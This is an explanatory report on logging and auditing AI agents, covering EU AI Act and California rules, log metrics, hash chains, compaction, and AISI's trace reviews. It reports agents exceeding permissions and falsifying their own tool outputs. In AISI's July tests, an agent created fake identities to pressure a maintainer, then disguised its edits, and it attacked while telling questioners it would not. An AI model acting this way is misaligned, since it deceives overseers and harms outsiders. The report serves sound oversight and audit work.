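The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, requires them to log events relevant to three purposes:

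- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification that its original assessment did not foresee;
- helping the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it after sale;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor how it operates.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out.

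Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Any exception is most likely to come from data protection law.

Six months may be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth of its 2026 incidents. The Act's logging rules would probably not have covered those internal tests, but a deployer could discover a problem just as late. The clerk of a U.S. federal court must keep a reporter's notes for ten years. A longer period might be "appropriate" for some AI systems, but companies initially have to decide this themselves.

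### When the EU rules start

None of these logging duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now August 2, 2028. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

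Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to the preamble, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell its first unit in November 2027 and keep selling that model for years without the required logs, as long as the design did not change significantly.

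Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a system before December 2027 could still go more than two years without a duty under the Act to log what the system does.

### The unfinished logging standard

Article 12 is so general that much will depend on a technical standard. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows an official European standard complies with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

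The logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and its listed publication date is May 30, 2027, which would leave the Commission about six months to review it before the first deadline. The standard draws on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Luxembourg's standards office listed both as under development in July (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

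The European logging standard might arrive on time because of a temporary shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the response to it is positive. Comments on the draft would then have to wait for the next version, so if the logging standard skips the vote, any gap that reviewers found this year could remain in the first edition.

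The draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. But it defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, and a system can meet both conditions while still producing a misleading summary.

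The draft's retention rule improves on a fixed minimum because it allows for mistakes that surface late. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, providers would have to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which means estimating in advance how long that might take.

### Whether an EU log would show the refusal

If police in an EU country gave the recording of the traffic stop to a system that evaluates evidence, and its summary omitted the driver's refusal, the logging requirement could apply because Annex III includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. Annex III doesn't clearly include tools that only draft reports, so a European version of Draft One might not have to log anything.

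The evidence system's log might contain the time, the software version, the name of the audio file and a note that the job finished without errors. An authority could use these entries to check that the system ran as intended, but not to learn that the driver had refused. The refusal would be on record only if the log included the audio or a full transcript, or if the police kept the recording separately.

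The international draft allows an AI's inputs to be logged but doesn't clearly require it. Under CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, which reproduces a 2025 version of the draft, logs "can include" inputs, outputs and decisions, and organisations choose which events to log according to risk. Omission is an obvious risk for a system that summarizes evidence, so a careful provider would log the input, but a less careful one might log only errors and unusual inputs. If the system left a refusal out of its summary, that omission would trigger neither kind of log. The draft's rule about expected changes that don't happen wouldn't help either, because the software would first have to notice that the refusal was missing.

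It is also unclear whether a model's reasoning counts as a logged event. If the model had written in its chain of thought that the refusal was hard to hear and that it would leave the refusal out, that text would be the best available evidence of how the omission happened. The draft's list of possible log contents does not mention reasoning text. A regulator could argue that it is an output or part of the system's behaviour, and a provider could reply that it is an intermediate step. No court has had to decide, since the duty has not yet begun. In California, reasoning text probably falls outside the definition of a first draft, because it isn't a document or narrative intended as the report.

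Even if the law requires the reasoning to be logged, someone must control the log. A deployer that holds a commercial model's reasoning only in encrypted form could comply with Article 26(6) by storing it for six months without being able to read it.

### Who may demand access

SB 524 doesn't give anyone a new right to see a first draft. A defendant can seek it through the ordinary disclosure rules in a criminal case, but a driver whom the police search and then release has no such case. Journalists and researchers will also have trouble, because California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF found when it tried to obtain AI-drafted reports.

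The EU rules are clearer about access for public bodies. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority can demand a system's logs from its provider with a reasoned request. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its direct supervision to give access to their systems and retain data it needs. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get documentation by applying to the national authority that supervises the AI system.

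The driver in the example has none of these powers. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, but an explanation is another account rather than the log itself. Data protection law may entitle the driver to some of their personal data from the log. National rules of criminal procedure would determine whether a defence expert could get the rest.

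According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, the international draft requires third parties to have permission and to be able to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions are sensible for recordings of private conversations, provided the logs are kept long enough to allow for an appeal.

Anyone who gets a record still has to decide whether to trust it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues that an outsider needs to be able to believe a log "without believing you". Under SB 524, the agency whose officer signed the report keeps the first draft, and the law doesn't require any protection against later changes.

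### Arguments against keeping records longer

The strongest objection is privacy. Body cameras record victims, bystanders and the insides of people's homes. A log that includes full inputs creates another copy of this material, and the longer an organisation keeps it, the more likely it is to leak. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, found passwords in published agent logs. The international draft allows organisations to limit what they log, or how long they keep it, to protect personal data.

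This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary copies and restrict who can read them, but a weaker reason not to keep an AI's first draft, which usually contains little personal information that isn't in the report or the recording. Organisations could delete more sensitive logs on a fixed schedule unless someone disputes the result. But a dispute can stop the deletion only if the affected person finds out in time. The driver knows that they refused the search, whereas a person turned down for a loan may not know that an AI summary left out part of their income. The normal retention period therefore has to be long enough for people to learn of the decision, get advice and object.

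Cost is a less persuasive objection to keeping text. The international draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, but storage is cheap. The 13-million-token agent run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would take up about 50 megabytes as plain text, roughly as much as a minute of phone video. Searching and redacting records costs far more, but most of that work, like translating court recordings, can wait until someone asks for the records.

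Axon's worry about disclosure also has some merit, because an officer who correctly fixes an AI mistake could face hostile questions about a sentence they never wrote. California law addresses this by saying that a draft is not the officer's statement. According to EFF, prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help. That avoids the problem of keeping drafts, but it also gives up whatever time the tools save.

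Trade secrets hardly matter under SB 524, because the vendor has already given the draft to the police. They matter more for logs that contain a model's instructions or reasoning, but confidential access would protect those secrets while preserving the evidence. The EU takes a similar approach in the AI Office's investigations. When a company asks to see the Office's file on it, the terms of disclosure must take account of business secrets, but the Office can still use and disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation.

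## What an agent log must contain and how it is protected

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 524 leave most details of AI logs to the organisations that keep them. For an agent's log, the organisation has to decide which actions to record, how much to store about each one, and how to stop anyone from changing the log later.

### Two measures of a log

A log can omit an action, or include it without the details a reviewer needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the result. The paper defines a separate measure for each problem.

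*Action Coverage Rate* (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and the handing of tasks to other agents. If R is the set of relevant actions and C is the set of those with at least one recorded field, then

`ACR = |C| / |R|`

*Record Fidelity* (RF) covers only the actions that appear in the log. For each action s, N(s) is the smallest set of fields a reviewer needs to reconstruct its effect, and L(s) is the set of fields the log holds:

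`RF = (1 / |C|) × Σ ( |N(s) ∩ L(s)| / |N(s)| )`, summed over every s in C

In words, RF is the average share of the needed fields that the log kept.

Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions, and a reviewer needs four fields for each: the tool, the exact command, the result and the time. The log contains nine of the actions, so ACR is 0.9. Six of the nine entries are complete. If the other three hold only a serial number, RF is 6/9, or 0.67. If they also name the tool, each counts as a quarter of a complete entry, and RF rises to 6.75/9, or 0.75.

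A log in which all nine entries lacked the result would also score 0.75, although a reviewer couldn't fully reconstruct any of the actions, so it helps to also report the plain count, which here is six out of ten. Neither measure gives more weight to important actions, so an ACR of 0.9 isn't reassuring if the missing action is the one that deleted the customer records. ACR is also hard to calculate in practice, because a log with nine entries doesn't show that there was a tenth action, and the total has to come from another record.

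A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the rule is that a person must approve every deletion and the log has no field for approvals, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent complied, however many entries the log has. The events leading up to an action matter too. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell that the agent first tried to send a different one.

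Their evidence on existing systems is mostly indirect. They ran a security scanner on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Such weaknesses make a system's records less trustworthy, but they don't show what its logs contain. Some findings may also be false alarms. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged plug-in permissions that OpenClaw grants on purpose.

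Their survey of earlier work is more relevant to logs. Only two of the approaches they reviewed protected records in a way that would reveal later changes. They did not examine commercial systems, which may do better.

Speed is not a good reason for this neglect. In a test of a tool that some of the same researchers built, checking each tool call before it ran and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

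### What one entry should hold

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action. For the command that deleted the customer records, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Content for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Intent | The delete command the model proposed, with its date filter |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the command, and their verdicts |
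| Human approval | None before the command ran |
| Execution | The command exactly as the software sent it to the database |
| Effects | The 1,204 records removed, with their numbers and dates |
| Context provenance | The earlier query that showed five records; the fact that this was the live database |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | None, because no other agent assigned the work |

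The context field would be especially useful to the approver because it connects the deletion to the five records the agent had based its filter on. Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a test on artificial data, a search by field for decisions made by automatic rules returned only relevant entries, while about 99% of the results from an ordinary text search were irrelevant.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's chain of thought. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some AI companies may forbid customers to log it. These are real obstacles, but without the reasoning an investigator would miss the agent's untested assumption about dates. A company could store the reasoning separately, under tighter access rules, and link to it from the entry.

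### Evidence from outside the agent's control

A software log of tool calls is a better source than the agent's closing message, but an agent with enough access may be able to tamper with the log too. Some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack deliberately falsified tool outputs in their own traces. A reviewer can be more confident if another system, which the agent can't change, has recorded the same action.

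*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. Under the firm's policy, before the agent sends an email with an attachment, a signed-in person must grant permission for that recipient and that file. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records permissions, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

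For one email, all three records agree. For another, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in its chat window. The gateway's record shows that the email went out, but the server's log is complete for that period and contains no permission for it. A reviewer with only the agent's log would probably have accepted the click as approval. For a third email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether the agent complied.

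One confirmed exception would disprove the firm's claim. To support the claim, a reviewer would need evidence that the records covered every relevant email and that each was sent with permission. The gateway can provide this evidence only if every external email has to pass through it. In the deleted-records example, the database could provide similar evidence by keeping its own list of deletions.

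Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a testing system, HarnessAudit, on the principle that evidence should come from channels that agents cannot manipulate. The agents work with simulated services in areas such as finance, healthcare and office administration. HarnessAudit logs every tool call, every file or record the agents open and every message between them, and captures the state of the environment before and after the run. The scoring rules stay hidden from the agents until they have finished. The scoring program then compares the logs with lists of what each agent was allowed to use, open and share.

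The researchers tested ten combinations of model and surrounding software on 210 tasks. Agents that completed more work were often less careful about permissions. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Agents in all ten combinations did worst at respecting limits on which files and records they could open. They usually chose a sensible tool but applied it to something irrelevant or off-limits, and someone reading only the final answer would have had no reason to notice.

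Teams of agents broke more rules than single agents. Scores for permitted tool use fell from 0.91 for single agents to 0.64 for teams, and scores for access to files and records fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

These models are now several versions old, so the scores may not apply to current ones. Fixed rules decided whether an agent had exceeded its permissions, but GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, graded the parts that required judgment. The published results are good evidence that an agent can reach a correct answer through unauthorized steps. They show how often agents broke rules, but they don't measure how often the agents' reports admitted it or how much worse a reviewer would do with only those reports.

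### Instructions lost in compaction

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces the agent's earlier context. According to Yue, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It kept trying to clear out old emails while she repeatedly messaged it to stop. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

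A log of tool calls would show the deletions, but it might not show that the agent no longer had the instruction when it made them. A reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had read the instruction and ignored it. The remedy depends on which happened. If the summary dropped the instruction, the operator needs to change how the software compacts context. An agent that disregards instructions it can see is a more serious problem.

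Researchers have found that this kind of loss is common. Shah and Kathrotia report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that the summaries tested for *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found smaller losses in a different test: about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build.

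Task scores barely changed when the researchers forced models with very large contexts to compact earlier, so a developer who watches only those scores could miss the problem. Saving the full context to a file before each compaction did not reliably improve agents' performance, but a reviewer could use that file to find out what the summary had left out.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model should write a record whenever information moves from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers, including reading a web page, saving something to long-term memory, handing a task to another agent and compaction. The procedure for compaction has four main steps:

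1. Before the agent reads material from outside, the software extracts the user's constraints from the user's own messages and stores them as a fixed list. This prevents a malicious web page from altering the list.
2. After each compaction, a model checks whether every constraint on the list is still in the summary.
3. If one is missing, a fixed rule blocks the summary or restores the constraint.
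4. The software records what the summary kept and dropped, the checking model's instructions and answer, and a link to the full earlier context.

In Yue's case, the list would have included the instruction to wait. The software could have restored the instruction before the agent touched another email. If that had failed, the record would still have shown which compaction removed it.

To test the idea, Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and ran it on 240 multi-step agent runs. Half of the runs contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a dropped constraint, a reused approval, or an untrusted note that was later treated as authoritative.

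| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, fixed and model checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The fixed checks, which mostly compare identifiers and hashes, missed ten of the 120 faults. All ten were constraints that disappeared when the summary reworded the user's instructions. Detecting those requires a model that can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fixed checks took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the records averaged about 500 bytes, or half a megabyte for a thousand transfers.

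These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to reveal. They acknowledge that they have not tested it widely on live agents, and that nobody has measured how well the model check works on real failures or how much it costs. An attacker might deceive the checking model, flood the log with events, or steer the agent towards a route the software doesn't record. The design assumes that the surrounding software is sound and that the operator won't rewrite the log.

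### How a hash chain reveals changes

An operator that deleted 37 current customer records by mistake has a motive to rewrite the log. A common safeguard is a *hash chain*, which ties each entry to all the earlier ones.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length value. The same data always gives the same value, and even a small change gives a different one. With a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same value. In a hash chain, the software calculates a value for each entry from the entry itself and the previous value:

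`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)`

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its chain value, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

A much simpler function can stand in for H to show the arithmetic. Multiply the previous value by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Let h₀ be 0, and suppose someone changes the second entry from 1,204 deletions to 1,167:

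| Entry | Original number | Chain value | Number after the change | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records inspected | 5 | 005 | 5 | 005 |
| 2. Records deleted | 1,204 | 239 | 1,167 | 202 |
| 3. Reports sent | 1 | 674 | 1 | 415 |
| 4. Approvals received | 1 | 719 | 1 | 906 |

The second value in the original log is 7 × 5 + 1,204 = 1,239, which leaves 239. The third is 7 × 239 + 1 = 1,674, which leaves 674. After the change, the second value is 202, which changes the third and fourth values even though their entries are the same as before. With this toy function, a forger could easily adjust another entry so that the chain ended in 719 again, but SHA-256 makes that impractical.

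If the forger changes the entry but leaves the old values in place, anyone who recalculates them will see that they don't match. But a forger who controls the whole log can make the altered log consistent by recalculating the values too, and replacing 239, 674 and 719 with 202, 415 and 906. Someone can also delete the fourth entry and leave a valid chain of three.

Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold the last value. If the operator sent 719 to an outside auditor on the night of the deletion, a log that ends in 906 or 674 can't be the same log. The auditor can keep the number without seeing the entries. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a protected log that the operator runs within its own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

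If the operator sends a value every hour, it can still rewrite entries made since it last sent one without detection. A signature added today also can't show that nobody changed the log yesterday.

Organisations that agree on a neutral party in advance can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. Those that can't agree can use the approach of Bindschaedler and colleagues, who publish the values on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. This costs about $2.30 per 100,000 entries if the software publishes one value for every hundred. In their tests on artificial data, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different versions of the log to different people.

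A mismatch shows only that something has changed. An auditor who has just the number 719 can't tell which entry is false or what it originally contained. To recover the original, the auditor needs a copy of the log that the forger couldn't reach.

### False and missing entries

If the software had recorded 1,167 deletions in the first place, the chain would have ended in 906, the auditor would have received 906, and every later check would have succeeded. A hash chain can show that an entry hasn't changed since someone lodged the value, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that their system can't guarantee the truth of new entries once an attacker has taken over the machine that writes them.

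An action that the software never logged also leaves no gap in the chain. If the agent ran a second delete command through a route the logging software didn't cover, the software would still number the entries one to four, and every value would be correct. Numbering helps reveal entries that someone removed later, but it can't reveal actions that were never logged.

A reviewer can find missing and false entries in an agent's log by comparing it with a record from another system. If the database's own list shows 1,204 deletions and the agent's log shows 1,167, one of them is wrong. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking in both directions, because an entry only in the database's list points to an omission, while an entry only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened. The comparison can't reveal an action that neither system recorded.

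### Logs that expose users and workers

A complete log of an office agent's work may contain customers' messages, passwords, medical details and a minute-by-minute account of what employees asked it to do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that such logs can expose this material to developers and auditors who don't need it. An employer could also use a log meant for investigating agents to monitor its staff.

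In a review of 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only nine clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. Just one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and have it reviewed. One person did most of the coding of the documents. Companies may also have safeguards they don't publish, so these figures describe what outsiders can learn rather than how many systems protect privacy.

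Shi and DiFranzo propose keeping one record of each action and giving people different views of it. A developer would see detailed steps and errors. An auditor would see permissions, software versions and any decision to override a check. A user would see the important steps and what they can still change. Anyone else affected by the action would see only the part that concerns them, the authority for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. Every view would carry the same action identifier, so anyone investigating a complaint could find the original entry.

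In the deleted-records example, a customer who asks on day 45 where their account went could learn that an agent deleted it on a certain date under a rule for records older than 90 days. The customer would know at once that the rule didn't apply to them, without seeing the other 1,203 records. An auditor could use the identifier to open the full list and look for more mistakes.

However, a view is itself a rendering, so the operator could leave something out of it. Encryption can help. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, the chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The full content of each action is stored elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys, decrypt those entries, and check that they match the hashes in the chain. The auditor then has the original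 entries instead of a summary, and the other 997 remain private. Once the retention period ends, the operator could also delete sensitive content without breaking the chain, although nobody could check that content afterwards.

A plain hash of an email address doesn't hide it well, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that require a secret key. However, if something from a conversation enters an agent's long-term memory, they would keep the relevant part of the conversation for as long as the memory lasts, which could extend retention to years.

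Selective access also requires the auditor to know which three actions to ask about and the operator to provide the keys. A court that wants to look for further mistakes might order the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, which would reveal every entry in it. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed logs can conflict with data protection rules and leave open which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

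## Reviewing agent traces when there are too many to read

Auditors who can open any entry in an agent's log still need to know which ones to open. They can't read thousands of long traces in full, so they have software or another AI model do most of the reading and then must decide how far to trust its report.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on this problem since at least 2025. In July 2026 it had to review 122 runs in a hurry after some of the agents it was testing attacked people outside the test.

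### Using traces to explain test scores

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The study produced 6,390 traces, an average of ten per task for each agent, and many were as long as a novel.

AISI wanted to know whether the agents' pass rates reflected their real ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the AI company's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on hard tasks, and about 30% of their messages said in effect that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they had been told to call one every turn. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, even though the model may have had the skill to do the task.

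This kind of count doesn't have to be exact. A refusal rate of 10% means about 71 refusals among one agent's 710 traces, and a scan that misses five of them still gives a useful figure. But a search for one dangerous act fails if it misses that act.

AISI and the company Meridian Labs have since built tools for reviewing traces. AISI describes one, Inspect Scout, as a tool for systematic, quantitative analysis of traces. Transect builds on Inspect Scout and shows a long run on a single timeline. CAISI, the U.S. government's counterpart to AISI, had too many traces for people to read, so it also used AI reviewers to look for models that cheat on tests.

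### A warning from outside the traces

In the July tests, AISI set seven models a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

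Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

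The behaviour had started on July 25, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no system built to monitor the tests in real time. It was also fortunate that the agent used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project, because the same attack over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

AISI needed the traces to learn about the fake identities and why the agent had created them, because network data alone could not have revealed either. Reviewers also had to compare traces from different runs, because one agent had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A reviewer who summarised each run separately could easily have missed the connection.

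AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. An agent that sends harmful messages to strangers can do damage long before anyone reviews its finished trace.

### Searching for actions as well as reasoning

In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, with technical details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the agent's run up to just before it submitted the malicious code, compacted it into a summary, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach the internet.

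Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When asked directly, though, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A reviewer who had questioned the model instead of reading its actions would have been reassured.

In the follow-up, among runs in which a model attacked, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. A scan that looked only for such reasoning would therefore have missed 43% to 89% of a model's attacks. Searching for actions, such as opening an account or submitting code to an outside project, should work better because these leave tool calls whatever the model writes about them.

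Reviewers also need a rule for traces in which the model dismisses its surroundings as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating bad behaviour in such a trace as important evidence of a problem. That seems right, because similar reasoning by Mythos 5 would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the model's attack in Anthropic's own tests. The behaviour recurred across 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and six of the eight models tested did so at least once.

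Good behaviour in a trace can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models rarely or never delivered the code, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had improved or had recognised what the researchers were testing.

### Summaries of summaries

When there are too many summaries to read, an organisation can have models summarise the summaries. Suppose a company has 1,000 traces from one night. A model writes a paragraph about each, other models combine the paragraphs in batches of 20, and a final model turns the 50 batch summaries into one page for a manager.

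The job that deleted 37 current customer records might pass through these layers as follows:

1. The paragraph on the trace reads, "Deleted 1,204 records older than 90 days. Some dates were in a different format."
2. The batch summary reads, "Twenty clean-up jobs finished, one with minor formatting differences."
3. The manager's page reads, "Database maintenance ran normally."

The first paragraph already contains a false statement and omits the key fact, that the different format caused the agent to delete the wrong records. The later models could not correct this because they never saw the trace. They also removed the remark about formats, the only clue that might have prompted someone to investigate.

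Once one layer of summary leaves out a fact, every later layer will lack it too. The company can still recover the fact from the trace, if someone has a reason to look. Once it deletes the trace, nobody can recover the fact from any of the summaries. A company that wants to save storage should therefore delete the traces last. Keeping the intermediate summaries as well, each linked to the text it summarizes, would let a reviewer find the layer where something went wrong.

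Helper agents, which can write most of a trace, make review harder. Transect's built-in labels for helpers describe the instructions the main agent gave them, so a helper that did something else would have a misleading label. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this, and a reviewer can follow the label back to the run.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 includes a related failure, in which automatic review passed nothing on. It affected conversations on the platforms where people outside the company give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters' blocking and, with it, their logging, so reviewers never received any flagged conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had produced around 133 million exchanges. Finding the dangerous ones later would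 take a huge search, which was possible only because the raw text still existed.

### A ledger that many checks can share

A summary is usually written for one purpose and may leave out details that a new question depends on. For example, a company might forbid agents in November from emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned, and want to know whether any agent had emailed such a person since June. Having a model reread every trace for each new rule is expensive.

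Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a cheaper method. One model reads each trace once and writes a *ledger*, a factual account of what the agent did, without being given the rules that will be checked later. Another model then receives the ledger and one rule, but not the trace. It judges whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The ledger format that worked best was a chronological prose account that named the people, amounts and files involved in each action, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens.

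The researchers used 900 existing traces, 300 from each of three collections:

- SHADE-Arena, in which half of the agents carried out a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned work. The median trace was 27,800 tokens long.
- τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service for airlines and shops, with a median of 3,600 tokens.
- τ²-bench, which covers telephone support and has a median of 3,700 tokens.

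Scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results, so the scoring did not rely on another model. The researchers also used 159 traces in which agents operated a computer.

They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a random rule-breaking trace gets a higher suspicion score than a random compliant one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader gets 1. The table compares results for one small model, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, when it reads the ledger and when it reads the full trace.

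| What the reader had to detect | Ledger | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action (SHADE-Arena) | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| The same, with rules that don't name the tool | 0.894 | 0.847 |
| A combination of facts (SHADE-Arena) | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| One forbidden action (τ-bench) | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| The same, with rules that don't name the tool | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Sabotage by an agent operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

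The short account probably beat the full trace it came from because a small model loses track of facts in a long trace. When the model listed the relevant actions before deciding, the two no longer differed significantly. On rules that combined facts, the model reading the ledger even beat a 31-billion-parameter model reading the full trace, although most of its gain came from a single rule about email recipients.

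Even at an AUC of 0.777, many violations go undetected. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to one compliant trace in ten, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations in that group. The larger model caught 45%, and the small model with the full trace caught only 6%.

How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how often someone checks it. On SHADE-Arena, writing a ledger used about 32,000 tokens and each check of it used 2,100, while rereading the trace used 30,000. A single check therefore used about 4,000 more tokens with a ledger, but eight separate checks used 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. The advantage can disappear if an organisation knows all its rules in advance and checks them together. In a test on calendar tasks that put ten rules into one request, rereading used about as many tokens as the ledger and was similarly accurate.

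Ledgers did worst where the evidence was in long command outputs or file contents, as the last row of the table shows. They also did worse than rereading on two rules that required judging what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information. On τ²-bench, where customers also use tools, the ledgers often didn't record whether the agent or the customer had acted.

The deleted records would probably have been a hard case, because the dates of the 37 current records appeared only in a long tool output. A ledger might have preserved the number of deletions and the filter but left out those dates. If the company later checked for deletions of current records, someone reading the ledger would find no reason to object, and every other check that depended on the dates would fail in the same way.

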